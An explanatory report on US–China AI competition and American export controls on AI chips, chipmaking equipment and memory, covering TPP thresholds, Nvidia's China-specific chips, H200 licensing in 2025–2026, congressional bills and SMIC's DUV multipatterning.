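# US-China competition in AI and the effect of American export controls on Chinese AI development

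## Why AI depends on advanced chips, and how the United States controls them

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to hold back China's AI industry. An export control forbids companies to send particular goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission. The US controls cover the chips that train and run AI models, the machines and memory that chipmakers need to produce those chips and, since November 2026, large amounts of computing time that Chinese companies rent on chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls.

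In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire attributes the entire American lead in AI to computing power, the amount of calculation available for training and running models. McGuire judges China to be level or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. This assessment helps McGuire's argument for keeping the export controls, but the way AI models work does make hardware important.

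### How a model uses computing power

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, used to predict the next word or piece of a word (a token) in a text. Training starts with random parameters. The model predicts a token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Almost all of the computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third.

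Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that involve each parameter when the model makes its prediction. The other four are used to work out how to adjust that parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022 and has become the usual standard of comparison, performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. One H100 at that speed would take about 200 years. Ten thousand of them, each reaching 40 per cent of its top speed, would finish in under three weeks.

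Running a finished model takes far less calculation per token than training it, about two operations per parameter, but a popular service produces tokens for millions of people every day. Running a model also depends heavily on memory speed, because the processor has to read the parameters from memory again for each token. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the fastest version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. If each parameter takes up one byte, the 70-billion-parameter model fills 70 gigabytes, and reading it all takes about a fiftieth of a second. A lone user would therefore get fewer than 50 tokens a second, however fast the processor was. Operators get around this limit by serving many users each time the parameters are read.

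McGuire estimates that the computing power used for a leading training run has multiplied by an average of 4.2 each year since 2018, doubling about every six months. At that rate, the requirement grows about 74-fold in three years. A country that added no chips would soon be unable to train a model of the newest size, unless its engineers found ways to do the same work with much less computation.

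### The parts of an AI chip and the firms that make them

The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or a finished package containing several dies. The research group Epoch AI divides the package into logic and memory. The logic die does the arithmetic, and its speed depends partly on its size and partly on its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. The node determines how densely a factory can pack transistors. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means denser circuits.

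High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking ordinary memory dies, sits beside the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. These wires are short and densely packed, so they move data much faster than the connections on a normal circuit board. Chipmakers cannot print a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers also use the interposer to connect two or more logic dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, a later generation than the H100, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Engineers call this joining process packaging, and a fault in it can ruin otherwise good dies.

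A handful of companies dominate these steps. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips but owns no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's logic dies and does most of the advanced packaging. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM, and the American firm Micron ranks third. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. ASML also leads the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

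China has firms at most of these steps, including the chip designer Huawei, the factory operator SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, but they have still relied on the foreign supply chain. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Most of the manufacturing in this chain takes place outside the United States, but American firms supply the software used to design chips and many of the etching, deposition and inspection machines in every advanced factory, including TSMC's. The legal reach of the controls depends on this American software and equipment.

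### Measuring a chip: TPP and the H100-equivalent

To write a rule about fast chips, officials need a number for speed. The one in force is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

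The H100 shows where a reader of datasheets can go wrong. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a trick in which the chip skips over zeros in the data. TPP ignores the trick. Without it the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion, and since this number already counts each multiply-and-add step twice, only the bit length remains to be multiplied in:

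1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the H100 runs half as fast, at 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work with different sizes of number on one scale. In the rule's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. That was the main threshold for AI chips in 2023, and the H100's TPP is more than three times as high.

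To add up a country's chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's TPP by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 8,000 and each one counts as half an H100. A million of them would be roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Comparing chips in H100-equivalents can mislead in either direction because it leaves out memory and software. Huawei designed two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic die but different memory, which delivers 1.6 terabytes per second in one and 4 in the other. Both count as the same fraction of an H100, even though the second can feed its processor two and a half times as fast when it generates text. The Ascend 910C comes close to the H100 on paper, but McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek,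 a Chinese AI company, found that it performed only 60 per cent as well. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips in general to perform worse in practice than on paper, because Nvidia's software is much more mature.

Huawei can have an advantage in networking. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips into one fast group, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. A count of H100-equivalents leaves out this difference, so it is adequate for a rough total but a poor guide to which of two similar chips a laboratory would prefer.

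### The legal tools

Congress gave the Commerce Department its current authority over these exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that authority to write the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items, including AI chips, and describe them in technical terms.

The basic instrument is the licence requirement. An exporter must apply to BIS before shipping a listed item, and BIS may refuse. The likelihood of refusal depends on the review policy for the destination. The October 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for applications to send advanced chips to China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. For other destinations the presumption was generally approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in one of the embargoed countries. A Chinese firm therefore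 could not improve its chances by having the chips delivered to a foreign subsidiary.

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody, in any country, may send controlled items without a licence. BIS added 13 entities to the list alongside the October 2023 rules, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. They were the Chinese AI chip developers Biren and Moore Threads and their affiliates.

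Biren, a Chinese chip designer, had relied on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its processors. A listing of this kind would stop American companies from selling to Biren, but on its own it would do little to stop TSMC. BIS can restrict TSMC's sales through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied the rule to the 13 entities along with the listing, according to Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*. Because TSMC's factories contain American machines, TSMC needs a licence from Washington to deliver chips to Biren, even though no American company takes part in the sale.

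BIS has a broader version of the same rule for advanced chips. According to McGuire, the rules together bar Chinese firms from using any foreign factory to make advanced AI chips, which forces that production into China's own, less advanced plants. By McGuire's count, TSMC nonetheless made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. The rules apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but their effect there depends on TSMC knowing who its customers really are.

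The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually issues these export controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. Companies complained about this after 2022 and asked for longer notice. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

### What each government says the controls are for

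American officials justify the controls mainly on military grounds. In the 2023 rule, BIS said the original measures were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". It reasoned that advanced chips are used to train advanced AI models, that such models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and that China seeks the chips in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also cited the finding in the 2018 act that national security requires the country to "maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Jake Sullivan, then President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had been blunter in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, when he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead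 as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds disinformation, the theft of algorithms, and "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" to earlier concerns about weapons.

That document hardly uses the term "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The legal meaning is unchanged, since SI covers whatever American law already defines as AI, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" in an export rule is an AI chip. Existing rules and contracts are exempt, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*,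 2026). In early December, several agency websites still mixed the two terms (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). AI companies use "superintelligence", in one word, to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

The Chinese government rejects the security argument and describes the controls as containment. When the first rule came out in October 2022, its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve American technological dominance. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round containment and suppression of China.

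The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A cluster of chips that can train a commercial chatbot can also train a model for military planners, so chip controls affect civilian companies even if their purpose is military. American commentators also describe the controls as reaching civilian AI. McGuire describes the goal as maximising the American advantage by hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, and does not limit this to military models. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to models "for military and civilian purposes". BIS has made some effort to separate the two. Its 2026 rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because BIS considers them a smaller threat. The rule does not exempt companies that train general-purpose models for ordinary customers,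 and the Chinese complaint is strongest in their case.

### The controls step by step

The first steps, in 2019 and 2020, targeted particular companies. The October 2022 rule was the first to cover a whole class of technology. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) names the rule's three targets as China's access to advanced chips, its supercomputers and its ability to manufacture advanced semiconductors. Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that the controls have tended to widen since then, though "in fits and starts".

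- May 2019: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- Mid-2019: Under American pressure, the Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse.
- May 2020: BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make to Huawei's designs, and widens it in August.
- December 2020: BIS adds SMIC to the Entity List.
- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines.
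- 17 October 2023: BIS announces two rules that tighten these limits and cover more countries.
- December 2024: BIS brings high-bandwidth memory under control.
- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- April 2025: The Trump administration stops sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet the limits, and reverses itself that summer.
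- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 8 December 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will allow sales to China of the H200, a much faster Nvidia chip.
- 19 November 2026: A new rule restricts large-scale renting of American chips to Chinese companies abroad, requires licences for chips going to five more countries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

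## Which AI chips American companies may sell to China

BIS decides which AI chips need a licence for China by setting numerical limits on their performance. After it set the first limits in 2022, and again after the second set in 2023, Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that were just within them. Since 2025, decisions about which chips may be sold have been more openly political. The Trump administration stopped sales of one of these chips, allowed them again, and then approved a much faster chip, the H200. Few H200s have reached Chinese data centres, mainly because the Chinese government has restricted them.

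### The 2022 limits, and the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. Its processing performance, calculated in much the same way as today's TPP, had to be 4,800 or more, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second, so the rule covered it and any chip that was better on both measures.

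Link speed matters because large models are trained on thousands of chips at once. After each step the chips have to combine the adjustments they have calculated, and a chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting for the others. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow links is therefore less useful in a supercomputer, even if it works just as well alone.

The controls applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, so a chip could be sold if either number was lowered enough. Nvidia kept the processing performance the same and slowed the links between chips. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. The H800 therefore kept the H100's full TPP. Engineers could recover some of the lost time by having the chips exchange data while they were still calculating. Chinese companies bought both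 models legally until BIS changed the rules in October 2023.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

BIS then dropped the test of link speed, the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its China chips, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under control, which caught the A800 and the H800. BIS also introduced a second measure:

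performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

*BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, from the law firm Wiley, describes performance density as a guard against workarounds such as combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. The rule has a strict category and a lighter one. Under the lighter one, an exporter could notify BIS in advance and ship if BIS did not object. Export Compliance Daily gives the exact values for data-centre chips.

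- Strict category: a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- Lighter category: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A small die of 200 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 10, so it falls into the strict category although its TPP is less than half of 4,800. To stay outside both categories with the same TPP, it would need an area of more than 625 square millimetres. A chip that needs no licence is therefore either very slow or large, wasteful and expensive to make.

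Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is large and wasteful in this way. It uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is also under the limit of 3.2.

The H20's TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35, so it is poor for training models but good for running them. A 70-billion-parameter training run that would take ten thousand H100s under three weeks would take ten thousand H20s about four months. But memory speed limits how fast the finished model can answer a single user, and there an H20 can produce 57 tokens a second against the H100's 48. This advantage shrinks when an operator serves many users at once or feeds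 in long documents, because the processor then has more arithmetic to do each time it reads from memory.

The 2023 thresholds did not limit memory speed. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS wanted to restrict chips below the 2022 limits "that were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Running models became a larger part of AI work soon afterwards, as developers built models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

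| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Legal without a licence until April 2025 |
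| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |

### The H20 stopped and restored

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory speed or link speed, which addressed the weakness in the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory, according to Saleem's *House CCP Committee's Chair*. In July the administration reversed the decision. The White House official responsible for AI defended the change, while the Republican chairman of the House committee on China promised to seek an explanation.

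In August Trump announced that, in return for the approval, Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

By then the Chinese government was pressing companies to avoid the H20. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks, which Nvidia denied. In December, McGuire judged the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, arguing that China made too few of its own to turn any down.

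On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and much faster memory. McGuire calculates that it has more than six times the processing power of the H20, and adds that BIS would not let a company export the H200's memory to China as a separate part. The H200's memory is also 20 per cent faster than that of the B30A, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation that Nvidia had designed for China and Trump had declined to allow.

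### The licensing terms for the H200

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just under the first limit. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company cannot design a new chip for China to fit these limits.

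The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them. It must also certify that its total shipments of a chip, such as the H200, to China and Macau will not exceed half the number it has shipped to users in the United States.

The purchase also must not be for a military use or user, and the buyer must screen its customers so that nobody on a prohibited list rents the chips over a network. Before each shipment is exported, an independent American laboratory must test samples from it in the United States.

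This last condition means that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must enter the United States before going to China. Exports to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). When the chips arrive in the United States, the government collects a 25 per cent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. The 15 per cent share of H20 revenue faced the objection that the Constitution bans taxes on exports, but that ban does not apply to a tariff on imports.

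From December 2025 to May 2026, American companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and received approval for more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, published the licensing data on 19 November 2026 using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. The committee also accuses Nvidia of seeking to sell through intermediaries that may have been fronts for smuggling.

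The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The rule bans military users, but all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms alleged to support China's military. McGuire told Reuters that over 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review. The four companies do account for over 30 per cent of the chips approved (272,000 of 879,000), but most of those chips had not been delivered. The department answered that its rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants.

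### Why few H200s arrived

By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that shipments had begun. He described them as "very few". The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each received roughly 10,000 chips.

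The delay was in Beijing, where China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times. Officials were willing to let in limited quantities of chips for training. The Information reported in July that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and that Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running models.

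The two governments also disagreed about where the chips should go. BIS reviews applications case by case only if the user is in China or Macau, so the presumption of denial still applies to a Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, for example. But Beijing wanted companies to keep most of the chips Washington allowed them to buy off the mainland. Hong Kong meets both governments' conditions, because American export rules treat it as part of China, but it lacks the electricity to run the chips. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by November, awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At up to 700 watts each, those chips would draw up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

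Chinese companies wanted Nvidia hardware. By the end of October sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which are slower but comply with the American limits, worth more than $35 billion at list prices (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of those orders (Stan, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, 2026).

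On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the arrangement with Trump, had resigned as chief executive the week before amid questions about ties to a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China.

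Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed weak Chinese demand. On 20 November, after Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200 "as they try to build out their own chip stack", and that they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said the H200 remained the best chip China could license. His explanation fits the Chinese government's policy but not the behaviour of Chinese companies, which were paying triple prices for H200 servers that their government would not let them import freely.

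### A forecast that failed

An early 2026 forecast by Erich Grunewald, who writes about chip smuggling and export controls, shows how much Beijing's refusal changed. Grunewald expected China to acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips during the year, with a 90 per cent range from 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would supply about 60 per cent of it, Huawei's chips about a quarter, and smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad the rest. The forecast left out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

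The forecast put total new computing power at the equivalent of 320,000 B300s. H200s made up 60 per cent of that, or the equivalent of 192,000 B300s. A B300 is a little over twice as fast as an H200 on the 16-bit numbers that laboratories commonly use in training, so the forecast implied well over 400,000 H200s. By TPP, which counts the B300's very fast 4-bit arithmetic, the ratio is nearly four to one and the forecast implied roughly 700,000. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Grunewald estimated that by 11 November only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the United States began to allow the sales, less than a tenth of even the lower number. With only 40,000 H200s and the rest of the forecast unchanged, the H200's share would fall to about 12 per cent on the 16-bit comparison, and the total would fall to around 146,000 B300s,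 just below the bottom of the forecast's 90 per cent range.

Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 may be low, because it came six days before Kress disclosed that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 H200s. Some of these could be in Hong Kong, which Grunewald's mainland figure would not include. But even if all 80,000 had reached the mainland, the H200's share would be only about 21 per cent.

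China's government, rather than American policy, kept the number down. By the end of May, BIS had approved more chips than the forecast required for the whole year. China's restrictions also weaken McGuire's view that Beijing had earlier refused the H20 to hold out for a better chip, because it should then have welcomed the H200. Beijing might still have been bargaining for Blackwell, but its restrictions lasted most of a year and left Chinese laboratories short of hardware. That is easier to explain if Beijing really wanted to protect China's own chipmakers.

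### Should the United States sell?

Supporters of sales argue that a Chinese laboratory has little reason to switch to Huawei if it can buy Nvidia chips. AI developers write programs for particular chips, and most have spent years working with Nvidia's tools, so switching means rewriting their programs. A laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia chips becomes Huawei's customer, helping to pay for Huawei's next design and to find the faults in Huawei's software. Kessler made a version of this argument when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

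American chipmakers also have a financial stake in sales to China. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue there before the controls. Most of the cost of a new chip is in its design, so more sales of an existing model help pay for the next one.

Opponents reply that computing power is the input China most lacks. DeepSeek has repeatedly named it as its biggest constraint. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Split evenly among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would give each company 750,000. A company that put its whole share in one place would have a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest in operation when McGuire wrote. Within six months of December 2025, when three million might have seemed an extreme assumption,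 exporters had applied to ship more than that.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, made a similar objection in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, warning of "potentially millions of chips" that were generations beyond what China could make (Moolenaar, 2025). At a hearing in January 2026, Mast argued that unrestricted sales would probably let China overtake the United States in AI. Witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but also warned that more American chips could strengthen its AI and its military (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)).

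The better argument for limited sales is that the United States keeps its newest chips and sells only a capped number of older ones. Even McGuire's three million H200s would be only about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia was expected to produce in 2026. American laboratories would stay well ahead in hardware, while Chinese developers would continue to use American products. Opponents compare the H200 with the chips China would otherwise have. An American company may consider the H200 outdated, but Huawei does not plan to release a more powerful chip until the end of 2027.

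Opponents also doubt that sales create lasting dependence. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that sales relieve the pressure on Chinese companies and give them time for "a fuller transition" to Chinese chips (FDD 2026). Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports this view. It tried to allow the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while reserving the work of running models for domestic suppliers. Such a policy would let China train models on American chips while Huawei keeps its customers. Supporters can reply that Beijing would hardly ration the chips so strictly unless it feared dependence on them. But that fear also makes the large sales needed to create dependence less likely.

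According to McGuire, officials approved the H200 partly because they feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. That fear is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's remark that China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". If Huawei is that far behind, withholding American chips carries less risk of handing it the world market, and the chips are worth more to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, suspects other motives and accuses Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in wider negotiations with Beijing.

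On the evidence from 2026, the opponents have the stronger case about large, unrestricted sales. The sales that took place were too small to confirm either side's predictions. They did not give Chinese laboratories a large amount of computing power or keep Chinese companies from turning to domestic chips.

### Attempts by Congress to decide

Members of both parties have tried to limit the administration's freedom to approve sales. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December. The January 2026 rule has a similar but milder requirement that exporters certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders.

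Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks after the H200 announcement. It would treat chip exports somewhat like arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress before licensing the sale to an adversary of any chip at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025)). Congress would then have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the licence. The president can veto a joint resolution, so blocking a sale the president wanted would generally take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

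The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from within the White House (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Mast drafted a further amendment on chip exports in June (House Rules Committee, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee then added the AI OVERWATCH Act to its defence bill for the 2027 financial year, which it advanced by 18 votes to 9, according to the news site Forkast. The defence bill still had to pass the full Senate and be agreed with the House. Mast published the H200 licences in November under the 2018 export control act, which lets a committee chairman disclose licensing data but gives Congress no vote on a sale.

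## Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, and the chips China makes itself

A Chinese company that cannot get Nvidia's H200 chips can order Ascend chips from Huawei. A separate set of American controls limits how many Ascends Huawei can make and how good they are. These controls restrict China's access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to the machines that print and etch circuits, and to foreign factories that might manufacture Chinese designs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and attributes much of that gap to the controls on production.

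### Lithography machines

No Chinese factory has an EUV machine from ASML, because the Dutch government has granted no licence to replace the one that lapsed in 2019.

The older DUV machines were harder to restrict because factories all over the world use them to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. In October 2022 BIS stopped American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supplying China's advanced factories, but ASML and its Japanese competitors could still supply them. Early in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to add their own controls, which took effect between July and September. Since then ASML has needed a Dutch licence to send China its better immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns.

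The allied controls had gaps. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Japan and the Netherlands often copied new American controls six months late or not at all. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to order years' worth of machines. Neither country had a matching rule on re-exports, so a restricted machine could still reach China through a third country. ASML could also keep selling its NXT:1980, even to some SMIC sites, although that machine can print 7 nm-class circuits if the owner accepts low output.

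The American rules depend partly on what the buyer's factory makes. BIS treats a factory as advanced if it produces logic chips below the 16/14 nm generation, working memory (DRAM) below 18 nm, or storage chips with 128 or more layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. A company with old and new production lines may therefore be able to buy a machine for an old line but not for a new one.

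### How SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV

The closest spacing of lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

spacing ≈ 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k reflects how well the engineers control the process. In practice k does not go much below 0.28. An immersion DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has an aperture of 1.35, so its limit is 2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 80 nm. The finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip are about 40 nm apart. ("7 nm" is the name of a generation and does not match any length on the chip.) EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print wires that close together in a single exposure.

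SMIC, which has only DUV machines, can reach 40 nm by printing lines at twice that spacing and then doubling them.

1. The DUV machine prints parallel lines 80 nm apart.
2. A deposition machine coats them with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of every line.
4. A further etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls of film now stand where each line was, so the walls are 40 nm apart.
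5. The factory etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below.
6. More DUV exposures cut the resulting lines to the lengths that the circuit needs.

Repeating the coating and stripping halves the spacing again, to 20 nm. TSMC used this method to make its first 7 nm chips in 2018 with DUV machines alone. But it replaces one exposure with a long series of steps, each of which takes machine time, can leave particles on the silicon and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres.

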